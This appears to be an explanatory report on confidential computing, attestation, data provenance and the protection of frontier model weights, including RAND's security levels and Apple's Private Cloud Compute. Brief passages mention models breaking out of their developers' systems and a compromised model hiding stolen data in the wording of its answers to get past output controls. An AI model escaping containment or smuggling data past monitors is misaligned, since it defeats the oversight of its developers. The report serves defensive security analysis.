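# Demand for Secure Computing and Data Provenance in Deployed AI

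## What secure computing and data provenance are

Secure computing means the hardware, software and buildings that stop people, including those who run the machines, from reading or altering AI models and data without permission. Data provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. A hospital might use secure computing when it sends patient notes to an AI model on a rented server. A picture editor might use provenance to find out whether a photograph came from a camera or an image generator. Both let outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to trust, and both rely on two cryptographic tools, the hash and the digital signature. Much of the argument over whether demand for them will grow as AI becomes more capable depends on what those checks can establish.

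### Data in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a disk, data in transit is moving across a network, and data in use is in a computer's working memory while the processor computes with it. Disks and network traffic are now routinely encrypted, but data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily cannot compute on encrypted data. It has to decrypt the data first, which leaves a readable copy in memory. Mathematical techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large AI models.

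Whoever controls the machine can read that memory. A cloud company runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. The hypervisor assigns each virtual machine its share of memory and can also read it. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), guidance from the French cybersecurity agency, states that even if a customer encrypts every disk and every connection, the provider still has unrestricted access to the memory of the customer's virtual machine. This matters even if everyone at the provider is honest, because an intruder who steals an administrator's password gets the same access as the administrator.

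When an AI model runs, valuable data passes through that memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), data in use includes the prompts, the generated text, the intermediate numbers the model computes, and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The prompts belong to the user and the weights to the developer, and often neither owns the machine. NVIDIA, which sells a remedy for this problem, describes a standoff among three parties in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. The model's owner fears that the machine's operator will copy the weights, the data's owner fears that one of the other two will read the data, and the operator fears that the software it has agreed to run is malicious.

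### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts and blocks the machine's operator from accessing. Confidential computing means running ordinary workloads inside TEEs so that data stays protected during processing. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that promotes the idea, also includes attestation in the definition, meaning that outsiders must have a way to check what is running in the environment.

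On an ordinary processor (CPU), the protection works as a loop, which ANSSI divides into three steps. First, the processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs to the running workload. It then computes on the decrypted data inside the chip, where other programs can't access it. Finally, it encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. The key stays in the hardware, where no other software on the machine can reach it, including the hypervisor, so an administrator who copies all of memory can't read the workload's data.

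Early TEEs for servers, such as Intel's SGX, enclosed a single program, and developers had to split their software into trusted and untrusted parts to use them. Newer designs, such as AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX, enclose an entire virtual machine. Existing software runs in them unchanged, and each virtual machine gets its own temporary key.

A TEE shortens the list of things a user must trust, which security engineers call the trusted computing base. On an ordinary cloud server, that list includes the provider's firmware, operating system and hypervisor. A TEE removes those, leaving the chip, the chip maker's firmware and the software running inside the environment. It does not keep a service running, because an operator who cannot read a virtual machine can still switch it off.

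Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which a CPU's memory encryption does not protect. The GPU needs unencrypted data in its own memory, and the connection between the two chips passes through hardware that the operator controls. NVIDIA has published few details of how it protects the data there and in transit. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the design from patents, driver code and experiments on an H100, a GPU from the first NVIDIA generation to have this protection.

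The GPU cannot offer this protection alone, so it relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. At start-up, the GPU's driver, which runs inside that virtual machine, and a small control processor inside the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. To send a program's data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the operator can see. The GPU reads the buffer, checks that nobody has tampered with the data, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The GPU returns results by the same route in reverse.

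A firewall on the GPU blocks the operator's usual means of access. Gu and colleagues tested it with a program that read all 4.2 million positions in the main window through which a host computer controls an H100. With the protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 positions still returned values, and because NVIDIA does not document their purpose, outsiders cannot tell whether they matter.

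According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other H100s, so data in GPU memory is protected by blocking the operator's access to it. The same paper reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. NVIDIA advertises encrypted links across as many as eight Blackwell GPUs, which matters for any model too big to fit on one.

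### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a distant party distinguish a TEE from an ordinary server whose owner merely calls it a TEE, which would otherwise look the same from a distance. The hardware signs a statement identifying the code it is running, and the distant party can check it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published a common vocabulary for this procedure in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. One of the paper's cases is a company that wants to run a machine-learning model on equipment that other people control. Suppose the company has put its encrypted weights on such a machine and kept the key. If the machine is built around an NVIDIA GPU, the exchange goes roughly like this.

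1. Long before, in the factory, the chip maker burned a secret key into the chip and signed a certificate for the public key that matches it. A secret key makes digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can check them, and nobody can forge them without the secret one. The built-in key is the root of trust, the thing on which every later check depends.

2. When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. To measure means to compute a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of a file. Code in permanent memory hashes the program that loads the operating system, that program hashes the operating system, and so on upwards. The TEE also hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine when the operator loads them.

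3. The company's server sends the machine a random number that it has never used before. Without this, a dishonest operator could save a good report on Monday and replay it on Friday, when the machine is running something else.

4. The hardware puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it. An H100's report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component. The GPU derives its signing key from the built-in secret combined with measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would yield a different key. The CPU signs a report of its own about the virtual machine.

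5. A verifier follows the signature up a chain of certificates to the chip maker's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy in case someone has swapped the one on the machine. It asks the chip maker whether any certificate in the chain has since lost its validity. Then it compares the hashes with a list of reference values. The chip maker publishes the values for its firmware and drivers, and the company supplies those for its own software. A single mismatch ends the matter.

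6. If everything fits, a key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. The report can itself contain a key for setting up an encrypted channel, as ANSSI explains, and the server uses that channel, so only the machine that passed the check can open what it sends. The weights become readable inside the TEE and nowhere else.

*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, which sells such a system, explains its commercial value. A customer who licenses a model and then starts a different program, or the same program with different settings, has the encrypted weights but not the key to decrypt them. According to NVIDIA, the exchange that releases the key typically happens once, at start-up, so individual requests to the model do not wait for it.

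The procedure also works in the other direction, with the user's device verifying the machine that runs the model. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, and private inference does this inside a TEE, which is supposed to prevent the provider from reading prompts or answers. The user's device sends its prompt only to a machine that has passed verification.

All of this establishes which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. Suppose a chatbot company's program copies every prompt to a log on a server abroad. Attestation still succeeds if the program's hash is on the list of reference values. To catch the copying, someone has to read the code and confirm that it is the code that was hashed. Code written in good faith can also have security flaws. ANSSI warns that confidential computing does not protect an application that has weak passwords or lets attackers send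 unauthorized commands to its database, and NVIDIA likewise excludes flaws in the application from what its system covers.

The attestation report also covers only what the hardware measured. In Confidential AI's own product, the measurements described the whole machine at launch, so two different programs started later on that machine had identical attestations. If attestation had been the only check, either program could have fetched the other's secrets, so the engineers had to add a separate way to tell them apart. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no commercial cloud customer could verify the full start-up chain of a confidential virtual machine, because the provider supplies the first software to run and often does not open it to review. Attestation also depends on the secrecy of a key in the chip, which attackers with access to the hardware have sometimes extracted.

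### Records of origin

Provenance applies the same hash and signature to files. For example, SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a text file containing only the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. The author writes a short record with that string, her name, the date and a note that she typed the file herself, then signs the record with her secret key. A reader who receives the file and the record hashes the file again, compares the result with the string in the record, and checks the signature with the author's public key.

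If one byte changes, so that the file reads "Hello" with a capital, the new hash begins 185f8db3 and looks nothing like the old one, so the check fails. A forger could write the new hash into the record, but the signature would no longer match the record, and making a new one requires the author's secret key. An honest editor who wants the capital letter adds a second record with the old hash, the new hash and the change she made, and signs it with her own key. A file handled by ten people can carry ten such records.

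A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. The author may have copied the content from a colleague and lied about it in the record, and a photographer can sign a picture of a staged scene. The reader also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the author. This is usually a certificate from an organisation whose own key people already accept, so provenance also relies on a root of trust.

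The two main ways to attach provenance information to AI output are signed metadata and watermarks. Signed metadata is a digitally signed record of origin that accompanies a file, as in the C2PA standard, known to the public as Content Credentials. It can record a full history, from the program that generated an image to later edits, and any tampering is detectable. But a screenshot doesn't preserve the metadata, because it isn't part of the visible content. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, such as a faint pattern in an image's pixels, that a detector can find.

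Text can be watermarked through word choice. In one common scheme, a secret key randomly splits the vocabulary into two halves each time the model is about to pick a word, and the generator favours one half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 are favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations too high, and would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. A ten-word sentence with the same lean has seven favoured words, but roughly one in six ordinary sentences of that length has at least that many by chance. A watermark therefore gives a probability, and detecting it requires enough text. It also carries much less information than a signed record, often only that a particular system produced the content, but it stays with the words when someone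 copies and pastes them. The absence of a watermark or signed record proves little, since many generators add neither.

Training data records describe files that exist before the model does, often billions of them. Auditors, corporate buyers and copyright holders want to see these records. A picture from an image generator can carry its own record, but a trained model does not carry its training files, so the record of those files has to be kept separately. Even a correct hash for every file in a collection does not prove that the developer trained on that collection and nothing else.

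Developers also have a security reason to keep such records. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily defended AI laboratories, compares outside data to hardware from a supplier because either can contain an attack. A signature is of limited help because it shows only that a file has not changed since it was signed, and the file may already have been poisoned by then. The draft calls for keeping outside data in an isolated staging area until software and a human reviewer have screened it, but describes reliable screening as an open research problem.

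None of these tools originated in AI. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the idea of a digital signature in 1976. According to ANSSI, a mobile phone industry group produced the first formal standard for TEEs in 2006, though phone designs such as Arm's TrustZone did not let a remote party check which code was running. Intel's SGX offered that ability in the mid-2010s, and AMD's SEV then extended the protection to whole virtual machines. Academic designs for GPUs followed, with Graviton in 2018 and HIX in 2019. NVIDIA later released the first commercial version, which *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) dates to 2023. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition behind C2PA in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

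### Model weights and the five security levels

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model if they also have its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. Stealing the weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to a study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on how to protect weights. RAND also put the cost of running a stolen model at an estimated half a cent or less per roughly 750 words, at the prices of the time. The thief could run it without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

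A RAND study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker operation a system should withstand, and suggests protective measures for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
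| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

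The figures for SL3 describe criminal groups outside the organisation. A disgruntled employee has far less money but far more access, and RAND put both threats in SL3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most of the operations in its row, but the standard for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most of the operations in its row.

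Confidential computing first appears in the scale at SL4. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 the study judged that it was not yet ready for production and that SL5 was out of reach. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip that can protect its own memory even when an attacker has compromised the computer around it. They find that Blackwell does not meet this requirement because it still depends on the CPU's TEE. RAND's benchmarks also call for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, so a TEE is never meant to be the only protection. Encryption cannot protect everything a developer wants to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which researchers remember and can reveal in conversation.

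## The view that more capable AI makes protection more valuable

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards, so the more a model can do, the more damage its theft does. This applies most to frontier models, the most capable of their time. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study that introduced the five security levels, said when RAND (2024) released it that AI security had until recently been mainly a commercial concern, but that growing capability made it important to keep the technology from people who would exploit it.

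Two more claims strengthen the case. AI makes attackers better at stealing, so theft becomes more likely as well as more damaging. And as AI output becomes harder to tell from authentic material, files of known origin become rarer and more useful, which extends the argument from secure computing to provenance. If all of this is right, more capable AI will create demand for protection even if customers and legislators do little to push for it.

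The case for this view comes mostly from RAND, the SL5 Task Force (a non-profit that works on defending AI laboratories against states) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because some of the same people worked on several of the reports. Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote both RAND's report on algorithmic insights and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Nevo worked on both RAND reports and wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. But the Task Force also drew on security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the current defences first-hand.

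### What a thief gains, and who could be one

IAPS puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labour. By December 2026, the Greek news site Protothema was putting the figure for the most powerful models in the billions.

Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the Task Force's draft standard, expect the value of protection to rise most inside AI laboratories. They mainly plan for a company close to fully automating AI research, which would gain more from having its model invent the next one than from selling access to it. A rival state would have a reason to sabotage the model if it couldn't steal it, since a stolen copy would let the state automate its own research with as many copies as its chips could run.

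RAND estimated in 2024 that an amateur trying to steal a model might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs it, while the best-equipped state would have more than 80%. Those odds assume that skill is scarce, but Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) concludes from the company's own cases that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. The security blog Educated Guesswork (2026) judges that AI is very effective at finding and exploiting flaws, and that this favours attackers and may do so for some time. Defenders have the same tools, so this doesn't prove that theft will become more common, but a defence that hasn't changed since last year now gives less protection.

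The best evidence for the capability argument is Anthropic's change of priorities, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early April, the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers out of training, and paused most new features. It also began to worry about its own models breaking out of its systems, which Thiergart and colleagues class as a kind of insider attack.

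In this effort, Anthropic mostly adopted ordinary security measures. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights, blocked outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity, and retired old configurations. It does not list TEEs among these steps. A more capable model therefore created demand for protection, but first for cheaper and more familiar measures.

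### Why a known origin becomes more useful

The argument about provenance is that a signed record from the camera that took a photograph adds much more when fakes are common and hard to spot. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 photographs of dented cars, 10 of them fake, and its staff catch nine of the fakes by eye. They accept 991 photographs, of which one is fake. Now suppose image generators get better and cheaper, so that 100 of the 1,000 photographs are fake and the staff catch only 10. They accept 990 photographs, of which 90 are fake, or one in eleven, so a photograph alone is much weaker evidence than it was before.

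More capable AI also makes it more valuable to protect the data that developers put into their models. Thiergart and colleagues point out that once models do security engineering and sensitive research, an attacker who plants material in the data could sabotage that research or steal the weights. A file from an unknown source could therefore do a developer more harm.

This shows that records of origin become more useful, but not that people will use them. The insurer benefits only if its customers' phones create the records and its staff check them. Forging signed records also becomes more profitable as they become more persuasive.

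### What SL5 would take

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of the SL5 standard in March 2026. They took the US government's general catalogue of security controls and added what a laboratory would need to defend itself against the most capable states. The Task Force wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to adopt it now. The first draft therefore covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

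The design puts one protected zone inside another. The outer zone, the SL5 network, has no connection to any outside network, though encrypted lines may join several sites. It contains weight enclaves, which are groups of machines that hold the weights and do the work that needs them directly, such as training and inference. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. Models that write and run their own experiments do so on confined machines in the outer zone.

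The last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave. It relies on weights being large and answers being small. IAPS describes frontier weights as terabytes in size, which makes them harder to smuggle out than an idea someone can memorise. If hardware capped the outbound flow at a hypothetical 10 kilobytes a second, a thief using the entire channel would need 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to extract one terabyte. The same channel could carry about 1,700 words of English a second, which is enough for a research team. Thiergart and colleagues leave each laboratory to set its own cap. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out only a high-level plan for a weaker model to carry out.

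Thiergart and colleagues concede that the method fails if the model is not much larger than the outputs it has to send. At the same limit of 10 kilobytes a second, a 10-gigabyte model could be stolen in under twelve days. The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the machines have to exchange large amounts of data. Anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, and they do not yet know whether distributed training could work that way.

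The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking out, and wireless devices are forbidden. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two staff with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Encrypted lines between sites pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw.

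A company could not add all these protections in an emergency. Arnold's August 2025 essay *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* argues that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models advance in months. New security features in chips take even longer, because a buyer has to persuade the chip maker to add them while the design is at an early stage. IAPS adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and that companies are now building AI data centers at an unprecedented rate. So if more capable AI does create demand for protection, much of that demand may come too late to affect how these data centers are built.

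IAPS complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. NIST, the US standards agency, has since drafted a guideline and was taking comments until 25 September, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). FAI's *Data center security standards for AI* finds that existing standards neglect checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that engineers save so that they can resume training after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. FAI adds that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not handle the volume of data in AI clusters.

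Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government help. A bigger difficulty for AI that the public uses is that the public can't reach anything on an SL5 network, so a company that sells access to a model has to keep a copy of the weights somewhere less protected.

### RAND's design for running a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses part of that difficulty. It sets out a strategy for bringing data centers that only run trained models up to SL5. Securing them is a narrower task than securing research facilities, where people change the code every day.

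The facility is divided into strictly separate parts, so an intruder in one does not automatically reach the others. Some of the parts are joined by data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who sends commands through a diode gets no reply by the same route.

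Users still need answers, so there has to be some path out. RAND wants engineers to formally verify the protocols that govern traffic between the parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. A design can meet its specification and still leak information. If the protocol lets any well-formed answer out, a compromised model could hide stolen information in the wording of its answers without breaking a rule. RAND also wants designers to leave out every feature the building does not need, since each one adds to what engineers must verify.

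RAND considers such centers buildable today with proven technologies. In 2024 its researchers thought SL5 was out of reach, but the new claim is about a more limited facility, with few outside connections, fixed software, and few people allowed to enter. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the constraints limit wider use. It proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim has not yet been demonstrated in a working center.

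### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A company at that level can hold off criminals but probably not a determined state. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, thinks neither company fully meets SL3.

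Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that news outlets carried. According to Protothema, OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and described several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that needs government and industry to work together. According to the Israeli news site ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers.

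Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its protections for model weights do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states with new chains of unknown software flaws. It believes no frontier developer yet meets that standard. The acknowledgement appears in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), as summarised in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed the protections against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The ten controls it lists include two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outbound bandwidth and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, but not confidential computing. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

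Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. According to the reported assessments, Anthropic has not reached that level of protection itself.

One could read the ratings as proof that companies don't really value protection. I think the better explanation is the one Rosen gives.

Reaching a higher level would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of new models.

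### A sum, and what it leaves out

If protection cuts the yearly chance that a model is stolen from 5% to 1%, it reduces expected losses by 4% of the model's value each year. That is $40 million a year for a model worth $1 billion to its owner, and $400 million for one worth $10 billion. These probabilities are invented, since nobody outside the laboratories has good figures, but whatever the reduction in risk, a model worth ten times as much justifies ten times the spending on protection.

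This is the capability argument in its simplest form, and it works well for costs that don't depend on the model's value, such as walls, guards and encryption devices, but not for delay. Suppose the $10 billion is the value of a ten-month lead over rivals. If isolating the network uses up one month of that lead, the company loses about $1 billion to save $400 million. A more valuable model doesn't change this, because the cost of delay grows at the same rate as the expected loss from theft. On these numbers, protection is worthwhile only if it uses up less than 4% of the company's lead each year, or about twelve days.

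This calculation counts only the owner's loss, and IAPS expects companies to underinvest in security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. The calculation still suggests that, as AI becomes more capable, companies will buy protection that doesn't slow people's work long before they buy an SL5 network.

### Are weights worth stealing?

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. The December report, as ynet notes, contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. Another known incident involved access to models but no theft of weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

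The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical US networks for months or years before anyone noticed. Most AI companies were also not required to report break-ins when IAPS wrote, and OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant one in 2023.

A more serious objection is that a rival can get much of what it wants without breaking in. In distillation, the rival sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which copies abilities without copying weights. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to actors linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. According to rud.is, Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful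 attack if they also improve the copying model on risky tasks. China has publicly rejected American accusations of this kind.

Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, which uses only the outputs that the model gives its users. Anthropic bans accounts and has its models summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full. It also has a smaller model paraphrase the text that Claude writes between uses of its tools. To test these defences, its researchers trained other models on the resulting transcripts. The models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic describes the defences as not yet highly robust against deliberate evasion. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a method that is even harder to stop, in which developers buy chat logs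 from services whose users were entitled to use the model.

A stolen model also loses value as newer ones overtake it. If a $10 billion model lost 90% of its value in a year, it would then be worth $1 billion, and the protection in the calculation above would be worth $40 million a year instead of $400 million. That rate is hypothetical, and the best models may hold their value better. But open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are only months behind the best models, so a thief who waits can get something similar for free.

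### The lead and the research behind it

Defenders of the capability argument can accept this and reply that the lead is still worth stealing. Each set of weights loses value fast, but a leading company soon has a newer set. To a state in a military or scientific race, a few months' lead may be worth more than the model will ever earn from customers.

A rival also cannot distill a model that nobody outside the company can use. Axios reported on one such model in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains and does not intend to release. Thiergart and colleagues expect laboratories to keep their best models for their own research, and the more laboratories do this, the less a rival can learn by sending prompts.

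Preventing distillation could make theft of model weights more common. According to rud.is, Anthropic argues in its August report that stricter customer checks and better distillation defences make the legitimate routes more expensive, so stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive. A company that restricts those routes therefore has more reason to secure its weights.

Research insights stay useful longer than weights because they carry over to the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, or 23 times over three years. At that rate, a rival three years behind that learned everything at once could reach the same performance as before with about a twenty-third of the computing.

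Secure computing protects only part of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which insights can leak, and the experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or listening to careless talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, a laboratory might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. The weights still need to be secured, because someone who has them can work out some of the techniques that produced them.

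## The view that customers will pay for privacy they can check

The capability argument concerns AI developers' own property, while a second argument concerns their customers' records. A model can draft a polite letter without confidential information, but it needs the contracts to review a merger, the ledger to trace an error in a bank's accounts, and the patient's record to suggest a diagnosis. As models get better at such work, a company gives up more by keeping its records away from them. Some companies can't or won't rely on a provider's promise not to read, keep or lose the records they send. On this view, those companies will buy from a provider that can prove it cannot read them.

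When OpenAI began testing a service with privacy that customers can check, on 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that stronger privacy protections would make frontier AI "useful for a lot more work" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Faisal adds that hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies have often refused to send their records to any outside AI provider.

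Providers also have a reason to want privacy that customers can check, because a provider that cannot read its users' chats has much less to hand over to a court. According to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times. The essay predicts that private inference will eventually become the default way of using AI online.

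### Three parties who distrust one another

Running a model for a customer involves a model owner, a data owner and a machine operator. NVIDIA describes a standoff among them and explains what each has to fear. One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does by owning Gemini and running the data centers that serve it. A start-up that rents servers is only the model owner. The model owner and data owner can't each protect their property by keeping it on their own machines, because the processor needs the prompt and the weights together in readable form.

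*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, proposes running a small program, called a loader, inside a TEE. The loader contains no secrets. The model owner sends it encrypted weights, and the data owner sends it encrypted prompts. Each owner checks the attestation before letting the loader decrypt anything. The loader then runs the model and returns an encrypted answer, so the operator handles only data it can't read.

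Attestation doesn't show that the loader is safe, so all three parties need to be able to read its source code and confirm that the running program came from that code. A model owner who compiles the loader could add a line that copies the prompts, and an operator who compiles it could add one that copies the weights. The best remedy is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time the code is compiled. Each party then compiles the loader for itself and compares hashes.

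A system can protect the weights but leave the prompts exposed, or the reverse. Some services decrypt a prompt when it reaches the operator's network, before passing it into the TEE. This can still protect the weights, but it gives the operator a chance to read the prompt. The label "confidential computing" covers decryption both before and inside the TEE, so a customer who wants privacy has to ask where it happens.

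The security of the weights also depends on where the decryption keys are kept. Model owners can conveniently keep them in the cloud company's key service, with a rule that releases them only to an attested TEE. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account can rewrite the rule and then decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. Generating and keeping the key inside the TEE avoids this, but is harder to engineer.

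When all of this works, the three parties no longer have to trust one another with their secrets, but they all have to trust the chip maker.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented system of this kind is Apple's. Since 2024, when a request is too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, the device has sent it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that originally used only Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the system.

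1. *Stateless computation.* The servers may use personal data only to answer the request, and must keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. Each server encrypts its storage with a random key and discards the key when it restarts, which makes anything left there unreadable.

2. *Enforceable guarantees.* Privacy must depend on technical limits that engineers can analyse, rather than on rules for staff. The user's device therefore encrypts each request to particular servers that it has checked, and the equipment that directs traffic between them has no key.

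3. *No privileged runtime access.* Apple's staff must have no way around the protections, even during an outage. The servers have no remote command line and no debugging tools, and they can send out only a fixed set of measurements and logs.

4. *Non-targetability.* An attacker who breaks into one server must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. A relay that another company runs hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is legitimate without showing who sent it.

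5. *Verifiable transparency.* Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers really run it. Apple puts the hash of every release in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and devices send data only to servers whose attested hash appears there.

The fourth requirement goes beyond ordinary confidential computing because it assumes that some attacks on the hardware will succeed. If a device encrypted each request to 10 of 10,000 servers, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt at most about one request in 1,000, and could not choose whose. To be reasonably sure of reading a particular person's requests, the attacker would have to compromise a large part of the system, which Apple is more likely to notice.

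The fifth requirement makes the privacy checkable, but the device confirms only that a server runs software from the log. Someone else has to find out whether that software is safe, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders saw it. The log would still hold permanent evidence of what Apple had done, which is a strong deterrent but does not guarantee privacy.

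Researchers get the software mostly in compiled form, with source code for some of the security-critical parts. Apple also offers them a simulated server that runs on a Mac, as described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. For the hardware, users depend on Apple and its auditors. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data center. Ernst & Young examined the claims about Apple's controls over this process in *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which covers the year to April 2026.

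*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that the first requirement can hold only if Apple never trains models on the requests, because a trained model retains some of its training data in its weights.

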